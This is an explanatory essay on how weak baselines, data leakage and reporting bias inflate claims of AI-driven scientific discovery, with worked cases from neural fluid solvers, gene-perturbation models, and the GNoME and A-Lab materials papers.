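# How weak baselines inflate claims of AI-driven scientific discovery

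## What a baseline is and how a weak one inflates a claim

Scientists use artificial intelligence to predict how proteins fold, simulate fluids, look for new materials and prove theorems, and many of their papers report that an AI method did better than earlier methods. Such a report is a comparison, so its meaning depends as much on the older method as on the new one. In one widely reported case, researchers from Harvard and Google presented a deep-learning model (a neural network with many layers) that forecast the locations of earthquake aftershocks much better than previous methods. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, then got the same results from a logistic regression, an ordinary statistical formula, with two adjustable numbers, as the technology site Synced (2019) reported. The deep-learning forecasts were as accurate as before,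 but they no longer showed that the task needed deep learning.

### Baselines, incumbents and null models

A baseline is the method, person or prior result that researchers compare an AI result against. It is weak if it is easier to beat than the best available alternative, or if the comparison is on unequal terms. The best alternative is often the incumbent method, the best one practitioners used before the AI result. In weather forecasting, that would be the physics simulation a national weather service runs every day.

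Two methods are on equal footing when they have the same accuracy target, budget, tuning and prior knowledge. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) point out in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* that most numerical methods run faster if the user accepts a rougher answer, so a comparison that ignores accuracy can make one run of a method look many times faster than another run of the same method.

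A null model is a simple model that cannot have the ability claimed. Researchers use it to test whether that ability explains the result. Genetics offers a clear example. Biologists switch genes on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes, and several teams have trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict those changes without doing the experiment. The hard part is interaction, where changing two genes together does something that the two separate changes would not lead anyone to expect. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models against plain addition:

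*activity with A and B changed = activity with A changed + activity with B changed − activity with neither changed*

This formula cannot represent interactions. The team gave the networks data on 100 single-gene changes and 62 pairs, tested their predictions on 62 other pairs, and repeated this with five random divisions of the data. The formula used none of the data on pairs, yet its errors were smaller than those of all seven networks.

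When a null model matches or beats a network on a test, a good score on that test no longer suggests that the network has learned interactions. The result does not prove that interactions are absent from cells, or that a network could never learn them. DeWitt Lab's *Additivity is all you need?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a protein-engineering system.

### Five ways a comparison can be weak

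Each of these has an invented example.

1. The rival method is outdated. A neural network plans delivery routes better than a program from 1998 that no haulier still runs.
2. The two sides have unequal accuracy, computing budget, tuning or expert hints. An AI system searches for a week on a thousand processors with a specialist's advice, and its rival gets an hour on a laptop.
3. Nobody tries a null model. A program detects anger in recorded phone calls with 90% accuracy, and 90% of the calls contain no anger.
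4. Nobody looks up earlier results. An AI system finds an alloy that a metallurgist patented in 1974.
5. The measure is not what practitioners need. A model predicts that ten thousand crystals would be stable, and a battery maker needs one material it can produce by the kilogram.

Even if a baseline isn't old, it can be weak because it was designed for a different task or set up badly. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues reviewed the papers that introduced the gene models and found comparisons that may have been easy to win. One paper used a baseline that was not designed to predict the effects of genes it had not seen. In another, a linear model appeared to be set up so that it predicted no change for any unseen gene.

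Expert hints are harder for a reader to spot, because they are in the instructions that researchers type into a language model. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran one AI search system on a geometry problem, fitting 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. With the system's default instructions, which include advice on where to put large and small circles, all three runs reached the best bound its makers had reported. Without that advice, only one of three runs did. The sample is small, but all six runs used the same system. If the two sets of instructions had belonged to rival systems, the difference would have looked like an advance in search.

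Null models are also useful for testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in software. τ-bench tests agents on customer-service tasks. Some of its requests are ones an agent should refuse, such as a refund on a non-refundable air ticket, and the score depends mainly on whether the company's database ends up in the correct state. An agent that does nothing leaves the database unchanged, so it passes these tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. A score of 45% is therefore 7 percentage points better than doing nothing on the airline tasks, but 39 points better on the retail tasks.

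The choice of measure can hide a gain as well as inflate one. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a reply to findings like those of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, tested 13 measures on 14 datasets to see which could distinguish predictions known to be good from predictions known to be uninformative. Average squared error, which is closely related to the main measure in the earlier study, often did badly. On the measures that passed, deep-learning gene models beat most of the simple baselines and in some cases beat addition as well. A review of the field, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, calls the question open and recommends choosing measures by the intended application. That seems right, because a laboratory that wants to rank candidate genes for its next experiment needs a different kind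 of accuracy from one that wants exact activity levels.

### Other faults that inflate results

Data leakage occurs when researchers test a model on the data it learned from, or on data too similar to it. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes political science research that claimed to predict the onset of civil war with well over 90% accuracy, a figure that turned out to come from leakage. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* covered 648 affected papers in 30 fields. Leakage makes the AI method's own score wrong, whereas with a weak baseline that score can still be accurate but the score it is compared with is too easy to beat.

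Cherry-picking is the choice of favourable examples within a study. Reporting bias is the tendency to publish successes and leave out failures. Both hide how many attempts were made to get the reported successes. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy describes contributing to reporting bias as a doctoral student. McGreivy tried a celebrated neural-network method on some simple equations from plasma physics, got decent solutions only to the simplest, and presented the failure only as a poster at an obscure conference. Strong baselines don't correct this bias. If twenty teams make fair comparisons and only the two whose methods win publish, the literature will still be too optimistic.

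Weak baselines are a separate problem from fraud, which is the invention or falsification of data, and from data that outsiders have reason to doubt. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) reports that, after a confidential review of concerns about the integrity of a preprint on AI and scientific discovery, the university concluded that the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse. A better baseline would not resolve concerns of that kind. Researchers can choose a weak baseline without being dishonest, because identifying the best competing method takes expertise in that method's field, which AI researchers may not have.

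### How a true result can carry the wrong size

Suppose an AI method solves an equation in one second and the baseline takes 1,000 seconds. The team reports a thousandfold speed-up, and anyone with a stopwatch can confirm it. Now suppose the incumbent method reaches the same accuracy in five seconds. The reported figure is a product of two ratios:

*reported speed-up = (baseline's time ÷ incumbent's time) × (incumbent's time ÷ AI method's time) = 200 × 5*

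The factor of 200 comes from the choice of baseline and the factor of 5 from the AI. If the incumbent needed only half a second, the AI method would be slower than existing practice, but the thousandfold figure would still be true. In real cases, AI methods are sometimes faster than existing practice and sometimes slower. When McGreivy and Hakim compared one highly cited fluid-simulation result with a stronger baseline, the speed-up fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold, which is still a gain.

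Scores work in a similar way. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, start from a trivial predictor, such as a rule that always gives the most common answer, and ask how much of the distance from there to the deep-learning score a simpler model can cover:

*simple baseline strength = (simple model's score − trivial score) ÷ (deep-learning score − trivial score)*

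If the trivial rule scores 50%, the simple model 88% and the deep-learning model 90%, the deep-learning model beats the trivial rule by 40 points. The simple model achieves 38 of those points, so only two required deep learning. The simple model's strength as a baseline is therefore 38 ÷ 40, or 95%.

Ellington and colleagues took 36 prediction tasks from papers published in the Nature, Science and Cell families of journals between January 2024 and September 2026. They had a language model, Claude Opus 5, write a baseline for each task, using no pretrained networks and only ordinary processors and half an hour of running time. The baselines' median strength was 95.5%, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published model.

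The baselines were only loosely "simple", since 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used a neural-network library. The language model could often read the published score it had to match, though not the test answers. On six tasks, all with raw sequences, structures or atomic coordinates as input, the baseline covered less than half the distance between a trivial rule and the published score, so most of the deep-learning gain remained. The study did not measure how many of the original papers had already included a strong simple baseline, so it does not show how often they exaggerated. It does indicate that deep learning in prominent journals typically adds less to a prediction score than a comparison with a trivial rule would suggest.

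### Two questions that are easy to confuse

An AI system can be compared with methods that don't use AI or with a simple use of the same AI, and it can beat either one without beating the other. If it finds a better circle packing than any human or conventional program has found, it has beaten the methods without AI. But if someone then gets the same packing by giving the problem to the same language model a few hundred times and keeping the best answer, the result is due to the model, and the elaborate machinery around it added nothing.

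*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026), the widest survey comparing AI with other methods, collected 2,507 head-to-head comparisons from 268 papers. AI performed better than traditional statistics in about 73% of cases, usually with more computation, and performed worse with more computation in 24%. Compared with scientific computing, meaning simulation from physical or mathematical principles, AI's usual advantage was that it needed less computation. Over the whole period, it used less computation but was less accurate in 45% of cases, and was better on both counts in 41%. From 2020 on, it performed better in more than half. "AI outperforms existing methods" can therefore describe two quite different trade-offs between performance and computation. The survey also relies on the baselines used in the original papers, so if many of those were weak, its totals are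 too favourable to AI.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives a more controlled answer for one narrow task, tuning the settings of a small language model so that it predicts text better. Each of nine methods had three 24-hour runs on the same kind of processor, starting from an error of about 0.991. An AI agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and rewrote the training code lowered the error to 0.9770, a real improvement, but a conventional tuning algorithm from 2011 reached 0.9768. That gap is about a tenth of the usual variation between runs, so the result is better described as a tie. The 24 hours excluded the time the language model spent thinking, which favoured the agent. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which a language model adjusted the proposals of another conventional algorithm. The language models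 date from early 2026, and later ones may do better.

The question of whether elaborate AI systems outperform simple ones has come up most sharply over code evolution, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and the system keeps the best-scoring ones. Gideoni and colleagues compared such a system with a much simpler sampling procedure on nine mathematical problems, giving each method models from the same family, the same instructions and $20 per problem. The simple procedure did at least as well on six. This result reflects poorly on the evolutionary search but fairly well on the language model, so it should not be counted as evidence against AI in mathematics.

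### Which check suits which claim

Checks on AI claims establish different things, so a claim can pass one and fail another. For example, experts may confirm that a discovery is real, but a novelty check may then find it in a journal from decades ago. A novelty check is a search of databases and literature to see whether someone already knew the result.

| Check | What it is suited to show | What it leaves open |
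|---|---|---|
| Review of published papers | How common weak baselines are in a field | Whether a particular method would beat a strong one |
| Expert inspection | Whether claimed discoveries are real and useful | How the uninspected ones would fare |
| Reanalysis of the same data | Whether the claimed ability explains the result | How the method does on other data |
| Test on a working machine | Whether a method works outside simulation | Whether the incumbent would have done as well |
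| Comparison with earlier records | Whether a result beats the best published one | What the older approach could do with equal effort |
| Controlled experiment | Which method, or which part of a system, makes the difference | Whether the result holds for other tasks and budgets |
| Novelty check | Whether a result was already known | Whether an earlier result escaped the search |
| Blind test, with predictions due before entrants know the answers | How methods compare when nobody can tune to the answers | How useful the winning predictions are in practice |

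Usually, only a controlled experiment can show whether an elaborate AI system does better than a simple use of the same language model. Old journals and databases record what people and conventional programs achieved, but they contain almost nothing about what the model would have produced if someone had simply asked it several hundred times.

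## Reviews of published papers: AI for solving fluid equations

A partial differential equation relates how fast a quantity changes over time to how it varies from place to place. The Navier–Stokes equations do this for the motion of a fluid, and engineers use them to estimate the drag on a car or the lift of a wing. In most practical cases there is no known formula for the solution, so engineers approximate it with a program called a solver. A typical solver divides space into a grid of cells and starts from the known state of the fluid. It then calculates the fluid's state in each cell a moment later, and repeats this calculation for thousands of short steps.

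A detailed simulation can take hours, and a designer comparing many shapes needs many simulations. Researchers have therefore tried to replace all or part of the solver with a neural network. They usually run a conventional solver many times, train the network on the results, and then use it to predict the results for new cases directly. Dozens of papers report that this is faster, sometimes by a factor of a million.

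### Speed at equal accuracy

In fluid simulation, accepting a rougher answer usually means using a coarser grid, and this saves more time than one might guess. Suppose a neural network solves a two-dimensional flow problem 1,000 times faster than a solver on a fine grid, but its answers are only as accurate as those the same solver gives on a grid 8 times coarser. Making the cells 8 times wider in both directions leaves 64 times fewer of them. Wider cells usually also allow longer time steps, so the solver needs 8 times fewer steps:

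*saving from the coarser grid = 8 × 8 × 8 = 512*

*AI's lead at equal accuracy = 1,000 ÷ 512 ≈ 2*

In three dimensions, the same coarsening would reduce the computation by a factor of 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096, and the network would be about four times slower than the conventional solver.

This is easy to miss because the team already has the running time of the fine-grid solver, which produced the network's training data, while finding out how coarse a grid would have been good enough takes extra work. The network's solution may also look like the fine-grid one in a picture, but McGreivy and Hakim point out that a coarse-grid solution often does too.

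### How McGreivy and Hakim graded the field

McGreivy and Hakim tried to find every paper in which researchers used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a conventional solver. They checked everything published since 2016 by each author they knew in the area, then every paper that cited either of two prominent papers, and added new co-authors to their list as they found them. This gave them 258 authors and 358 candidate papers. By their cut-off date of 1 April 2023, 82 papers met their criteria. Researchers claimed to beat a conventional method in 76 of these, reported doing worse in four, and had similar or mixed results in two.

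They then checked the main claim of each of the 76 papers, usually the one in the abstract, against two rules:

1. Compare the methods at equal accuracy or at equal running time.
2. Compare with a conventional method that is efficient for that particular equation.

Where they couldn't tell whether a paper followed a rule, they counted it as following the rule. Even so, 60 of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule and so had a weak baseline. Two more were doubtful and 14 passed. More than 40 papers broke the first rule, 25 broke the second, and a few broke both. Among the 14 papers that passed, the largest stated speed-up was four- to fivefold, while seven of the papers that failed claimed speed-ups of 10,000-fold or more.

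These grades are the judgement of two people, McGreivy and Hakim, who already had a view. In 2022 they gave a conference talk called *In Computational Physics, Machine Learning Research is a Speculative Bubble*. But they published their reasons for every grade and emailed the researchers whose papers they had graded. Fifteen researchers replied about 23 papers. Seven agreed, two supplied information and six disagreed, and McGreivy and Hakim changed six entries in response. An outsider can also confirm breaches of the first rule fairly easily, because the evidence is often a table in the original paper that lists two running times beside two different errors.

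The 79% is the share of published claims of success that relied on faulty comparisons. Those teams did not demonstrate the advantage they claimed, but it might still hold up in a fair test. The rate also can't be applied to other fields, because McGreivy and Hakim left out weather, climate, solid mechanics and quantum mechanics, and they say it is unclear whether research there has the same problems.

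### Ten results against stronger baselines

McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with better conventional solvers to see how a fair test would change the results. Some involve the full equations of two-dimensional flow. Others involve simpler related equations: the advection equation (which describes something carried along by a current), Burgers' equation (a one-dimensional model of flow that can form shocks), the wave equation, and Poisson's equation, which many flow simulations use to find the pressure.

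| AI method | Equation | Original claim | Against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | 2D flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Physics-informed neural operator | 2D flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Solver with learned components | 2D flow | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| DeepONet | 1D advection | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet | 1D Burgers' | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
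| Learned discretisation | 1D Burgers' | 4–8 times fewer unknowns | 2–4 times fewer unknowns |
| Neural correction to a high-order solver | 1D Burgers' | 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
| Message-passing solver | 1D Burgers' and wave | Much faster | 1,000 times slower |
| Learned iterative solver | 2D Poisson | Faster | 1,000 times slower |
| Neural Green's function | 2D Poisson | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

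The conventional solver won seven of the ten, and AI kept a smaller lead in the other three. The 7 in the first row is partly due to hardware, because the network ran on a graphics processor, which is well suited to neural networks, and the conventional solver ran on a laptop's ordinary processor. The team that made the 80-fold claim later repeated its comparison on specialised AI chips with a stronger conventional method, and also found the conventional method faster.

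The developers of the learned iterative solver chose their baseline carefully, but it was still weak. They tried several settings of a standard software package and used the fastest, a technique called multigrid. This baseline took almost 20 seconds on a grid of 256 by 256 points. McGreivy and Hakim solved a problem of that size in 12 milliseconds with LU decomposition, a textbook direct method for solving linear equations. Multigrid is among the best methods for large problems of this kind, but the direct method is much faster for small ones.

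McGreivy and Hakim mostly picked highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes. Those are the problems that have very fast conventional methods, so seven losses in ten is probably too harsh an estimate for the whole field.

### Physics-informed neural networks and missing failures

McGreivy and Hakim excluded one very popular method, the physics-informed neural network (PINN), from their review because specialists already knew it was slower than conventional solvers. Given a position and a time, a PINN returns the velocity, or whatever else the equation describes, at that point. Training needs no results from a conventional solver. It adjusts the network until its output satisfies the equation and the starting and boundary conditions as nearly as possible. This usually has to be repeated for each case, and for most equations it takes hours or days. McGreivy and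 Hakim say a conventional solver takes between a fraction of a second and a few minutes.

McGreivy struggled with PINNs as a doctoral student. In 2019 he took an example from the paper that introduced them and replaced Burgers' equation with the one-dimensional Vlasov equation, which describes the particles in a plasma. The output looked correct only after extensive tuning, and on a slightly harder equation no amount of tuning helped. A friend at another university had had the same trouble. McGreivy writes that the inventors of PINNs had noticed that settings that worked well for one equation could fail for another, but had shown no examples of failure. By his account, it took four years for anyone to publish a paper on how PINNs fail. The original paper had 14,000 citations by 2025.

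Later benchmark results fit his experience. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed published scores for eleven versions of the method on eighteen tasks and found that eight of the versions came first on at least one task. Only one version was reliably better than the original, by about 20%. Researchers still disagree about whether PINNs are useful for inverse problems, which involve working out unknown properties of a system from measurements of it.

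The review contains signs that failures like McGreivy's often go unreported. The ten replications make it hard to believe that AI wins often enough to explain the review's count of 76 claimed wins to four admitted losses. McGreivy and Hakim also read 232 abstracts reporting experimental results, all from papers that cited a well-known AI fluid solver. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative ones. In three of the 76 papers, the researchers had tested a strong baseline but cited a weaker one in the abstract. According to one of these abstracts, the new method often outperforms the standard finite element method, but in the appendix, a more accurate version of the finite element method beats the new method.

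They then compared the 76 papers with a sample of 60 PINN papers, whose authors must have known that their method was slower. Of the 76 abstracts, 80% gave the method's speed relative to a conventional solver, compared with 8% of the PINN abstracts. This gap overstates the bias, because papers were included in the first group only if they compared speeds. The PINN figures are still informative on their own, because all 60 teams had used a conventional solver to check their accuracy, yet 53 didn't report how its speed compared, even in the body of the paper. Some may have thought this was too well known to repeat, but a student new to the field, as McGreivy was, would not have learned from these papers that PINNs were slower.

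### Replies and later tests

Stephan Hoyer led a Google Research team that had independently reached similar conclusions. He called the review "a nice summary of why I moved on" from these equations to weather and climate, where AI has done better. The engineer Lorena Barba, who has long criticized hype in the area, saw the review as solid evidence for her concerns.

Johannes Brandstetter was more hopeful in *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024), where he accepted that fair comparison was a problem and called for stronger benchmark problems. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, makes a proposal along these lines, a set of shared tasks with hidden test data. Brandstetter also argued, as McGreivy quotes him, that AI might do better on complex industrial problems. He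 has an interest in the outcome, since he co-founded a company that sells AI physics simulations and helped develop the message-passing solver in the table. But the argument is reasonable, because no textbook method can solve the airflow around a car in 12 milliseconds.

In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) trained a network on 4,000 car designs to predict the air pressure on the bodywork, with an average error of 12% to 13.5%. OpenFOAM, a conventional package that is popular in industry, took about 31 minutes on 256 processor cores to reach an error of 12%. The network was much faster, partly because it predicted only the surface pressure, while OpenFOAM computed the airflow all around the car.

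This gives Brandstetter some support, with two reservations. First, McGreivy and Hakim consider OpenFOAM inefficient, and had marked papers that used it as doubtful on their second rule. A car maker that already relies on OpenFOAM would still save time by using the network, but the network's speed advantage might be smaller against a better solver. Second, the errors are not quite comparable, because Huang and Stuart measured OpenFOAM's errors against their own finer simulations of six cars and the network's errors against an existing dataset. The network's predictions were much worse for some cars than for others, and its worst prediction was for a rather tall car.

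Huang and Stuart also ran two simpler tests, on fluid seeping through porous rock and on two-dimensional flow. At errors of around 1%, the network was roughly ten times faster on the flow problem, whether both methods ran on ordinary processors or both on graphics processors. On the rock problem it was only slightly faster on an ordinary processor, and most of its advantage came from moving it to a graphics processor. The network could not match the conventional solvers at high accuracy. Eight times as much training data reduced its error on the rock problem from 0.92% to 0.49%, and larger networks barely improved on that. A conventional solver can keep reducing its error by refining the grid. So even when the methods are compared at equal accuracy, the better choice depends on how much accuracy the user needs.

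Comparisons can be unfair to AI too. In *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers*, Chatain, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2025) built a conventional solver that learns the coefficients of an equation from data, and found that its errors were 10 to 100 times smaller than those of several neural networks. However, they gave their solver a list of possible terms that included every term in the true equations, and did not give the networks this information. Some of the test data also came from a finer-grid run of the same type of solver, although the team checked that outside data gave similar accuracy. The result is good evidence that knowing the form of an equation is valuable, but weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, because the solver started with more knowledge of the equations than the networks did.

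### Counting the cost of training

Huang and Stuart deliberately ignored the cost of preparing the network, which suits a company that will use it indefinitely. For everyone else, McGreivy and Hakim recommend working out how many runs the network must do before it has repaid that cost:

*break-even number of runs = (cost of training data + cost of training) ÷ (conventional solver's cost per run − network's cost per run)*

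Huang and colleagues applied this to the paper that introduced the Fourier neural operator, the method in the first row of the table. Its developers timed the network at 0.005 seconds per run and the conventional solver at 2.2 seconds, a 440-fold speed-up. For one application they wanted 30,000 runs, which would have taken a little over 18 hours with the conventional solver. The runs took only a few minutes with the network, but generating its data and training it took about 12 hours, so the whole job was about 1.5 times faster. The break-even point was around 20,000 runs.

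That calculation uses the 2.2-second figure, which McGreivy and Hakim dispute. If their sevenfold figure held for this application, a conventional run would take about 0.035 seconds and all 30,000 would finish in under 20 minutes. The network would then need about 1.4 million runs to make up for its 12 hours of preparation, or fewer if the faster solver also generated the training data.

In their own test on the porous-rock problem, Huang and colleagues found a break-even point of about 30,000 runs on a 64 by 64 grid and 900,000 on a 512 by 512 grid. The finer grid made the network slower but no more accurate, because the network's errors came from its limited training data. A conventional solver on a coarse grid could therefore match its accuracy with little computation. The comparison is more favorable to AI when the training data already exist or many projects share them.

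### Leakage, a count without a rate

Reviewers can also look for faults on the AI side of a comparison. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton keep a running list of papers affected by data leakage, compiled from the work of specialists who found errors in their own fields. An early version drew on 22 such reviews, covering 294 papers in 17 fields, and by May 2024 the number of papers had more than doubled. In *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, they mention a prominent example, a cancer paper published in *Nature* in 2020 that had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leak.

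Kapoor and Narayanan's list can't show what share of AI-based science suffers from leakage, because nobody knows the total number of papers to compare it with. Its growth may only mean that more people are looking for leakage. McGreivy and Hakim could give a percentage because they began with every relevant claim they could find, faulty or not, but only for the one area they knew well. The list covers far more fields, and shows that the same mistake occurs in fields that have little else in common.

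## Expert inspection of claimed discoveries: new materials

Unlike a claimed speed-up, a claim to have discovered hundreds of thousands of crystals has to be checked by a chemist, who must judge whether they are new, whether they could exist and whether they would be useful. The baseline here is what chemists already knew. On 29 November 2023, *Nature* published two papers announcing large numbers of new materials. In one, Google DeepMind predicted them by computer, and in the other, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley made them. Within five months, two groups of chemists had inspected the results and found little or nothing they considered new.

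### How a computer predicts a stable crystal

A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in every direction. Researchers can estimate its energy with density functional theory (DFT), a way of calculating how the electrons in a material behave. That energy doesn't settle whether the crystal is stable, because the same atoms might reach a lower energy by separating into other compounds. Researchers therefore compare the crystal with its best competition:

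*decomposition energy = energy of the crystal − energy of the lowest-energy mixture of competing compounds with the same atoms*

If the result is zero or negative, the crystal counts as stable, or "on the hull". The differences are tiny, so chemists express them in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom.

A prediction that a crystal is stable depends on which competing materials are in the database and how accurate their energies are. Suppose a crystal's calculated energy is 30 meV per atom below that of its competitors. If someone later finds a competing mixture that is 50 meV per atom lower than the old one, the crystal will be 20 meV above the hull and no longer count as stable. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) examined 31 compounds that appear in more than one of three large databases and found that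 14 were stable according to one database and unstable according to another.

A stable crystal can still be hard to make. The calculation describes a crystal at absolute zero, but chemists usually make crystals by heating powders in a furnace, where the ingredients may react to form something else first. Chemists can also make many crystals that are unstable. Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, cite an analysis of the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of crystals that people have made. The analysis found that only about half were stable according to DFT, although 90% of the others were within 67 meV per atom of the hull.

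### GNoME and its 2.2 million structures

GNoME, short for graph networks for materials exploration, is a set of neural networks that estimate a crystal's energy much more cheaply than DFT does. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, first trained the networks on about 69,000 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT calculations. They then repeated a cycle of four steps:

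1. A program proposed candidates by replacing some or all of the atoms of one element in a known crystal with another element. Over the whole project, this produced more than a billion candidates.
2. The networks estimated each candidate's energy and filtered out those that looked unstable.
3. DFT calculations checked the rest.
4. The team added the DFT results to the training data and started again.

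A second version of the cycle began with chemical formulas alone. For each formula that passed the filter, the program tried 100 random arrangements of the atoms.

Over six rounds, the share of checked candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80% in the main version, and from under 3% to 33% in the version that used only formulas. This improvement is the AI's clearest contribution. Chemists had been swapping elements in known crystals for years, but without a good filter they ran most of their DFT calculations on candidates that proved unstable.

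The project found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with everything in the earlier databases. When the team also compared the new structures with one another, 381,000 remained on the hull. Earlier work had found about 48,000 stable crystals, so the team described its result as "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

Two checks supported the energy predictions. When the team repeated its calculations with a more accurate form of DFT, 84% of the new crystals with two or three elements stayed stable. Experimenters had also independently made crystals that matched 736 of the predicted structures. Neither check tested whether a chemist would regard the remaining structures as new.

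### What two chemists found in the list

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the first 250 of 2,047 entries in GNoME Explorer, an online collection with full structural details. They also examined ten entries chosen at random from the complete list, which by then contained 384,870. They asked whether each predicted material was credible (meaning that someone could make it), whether it was more than a trivial extension of a known compound, and whether there was any evidence that it would be useful.

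Some entries were hard to believe. One had 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms, far more than the metals could bond with, and the predicted structure was full of loose fluorine molecules. Others were credible but unsurprising. A potassium neodymium arsenate, for example, had almost exactly the structure of the corresponding phosphate, which chemists had described in 1976.

As for usefulness, 41,667 entries, or 11% of the list, contained highly radioactive elements. More than 18,000 of these contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are available only in tiny quantities. Merchant and colleagues had proposed some lithium compounds as possible battery materials, but Cheetham and Seshadri thought their chemistry would make them break down too easily. They also objected to the word "materials", which chemists normally reserve for compounds with some demonstrated use.

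The most common problem was disorder. In a disordered crystal, two or more elements share the same set of positions at random. One entry contained terbium and samarium, two metals with the same charge and nearly the same size, and the predicted structure had each in separate positions. In a real crystal they would almost certainly mix, and the mixed crystal would have the same structure as a known lanthanum compound. DFT calculations tend to miss this because they model small, perfectly regular patterns at absolute zero, while the heat of a furnace favours mixing.

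Cheetham and Seshadri found a known counterpart in the ICSD for the structure of each of the ten random entries. They concluded that there was "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility". They also considered the overall compositions credible and the underlying approach sound, and expected the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds that they hadn't come across.

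A sample of ten leaves plenty of room for these. If 26% of the entries had structures with no known counterpart, the chance of missing them all would be:

*0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05, or about 5%*

The sample is therefore barely compatible with 100,000 truly unfamiliar structures. The 250 entries from GNoME Explorer can't narrow this down, because they weren't chosen at random and the two chemists were looking for obvious faults in them.

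Their strongest evidence about the list as a whole comes from counting the symmetry types of all 384,870 entries. The four most common types, which made up about a third of the list, all lacked a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types in the ICSD, only one lacks it, and it accounts for 1% of known crystals. Forcing similar elements into separate positions lowers a crystal's symmetry in this way, so the problem must be widespread, although the counts can't be used to identify which entries have it.

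Google DeepMind told 404 Media (*Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*) that it stood by all the claims in the paper and that scientists around the world had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. It also said it had deliberately put different elements into known structures. This last point reasonably answers part of the criticism, since Cheetham and Seshadri count a new composition in a known structure as a discovery. It doesn't address disorder, which can mean that even the composition is just another member of a known series.

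### A-Lab's 41 successes

The second *Nature* paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The team chose 58 target compounds that were stable or nearly stable according to the Materials Project, and compared them with a similar database from Google DeepMind. A model trained on published recipes suggested up to five ways to make each target. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the product. If less than half of the product was the target, another program identified which reactions had gone wrong and proposed a new recipe. After 17 days, the team reported 41 "novel compounds".

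A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. The layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, so a powdered sample gives a pattern of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the layers, and their heights depend on which elements occupy which positions. In Rietveld refinement, a program adjusts a model of the expected crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. Two different crystals can have nearly the same pattern, so a good match is not proof. The chemist also has to check whether a known compound, or a mixture of several, would explain the peaks equally well.

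Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, asked this about every product. They had 43 to examine, because the A-Lab team had made two more by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. The team had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes, and Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four faults in 35 of these:

1. **Poor fit (18 compounds).** The model matched the measured pattern so badly, often missing strong peaks, that it was no evidence of what the powder contained.
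2. **Changed structure (8 compounds).** The structure that the team fitted to the pattern was different from the predicted one.
3. **No evidence of order (24 compounds).** The target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing in the data showed that the ordered version had formed.
4. **Already reported (3 compounds).** The supposedly new compound was in the ICSD.

Only one compound, a calcium iron phosphate, had no fault, and the experts provisionally matched its pattern to a known material too. They concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. Five of its products were lead antimony oxides that chemists had described in the 1980s.

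### How a known oxide came to look new

One of A-Lab's targets was Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of table salt, and they mix in any proportion, with the two metals scattered at random over the same positions. Chemists have studied these mixtures for many years. But the Materials Project database contains only ordered crystals, so its entry for Mg₃NiO₄ has the two metals in a regular arrangement. With no disordered mixtures in the database for comparison, this looked like a compound nobody had made.

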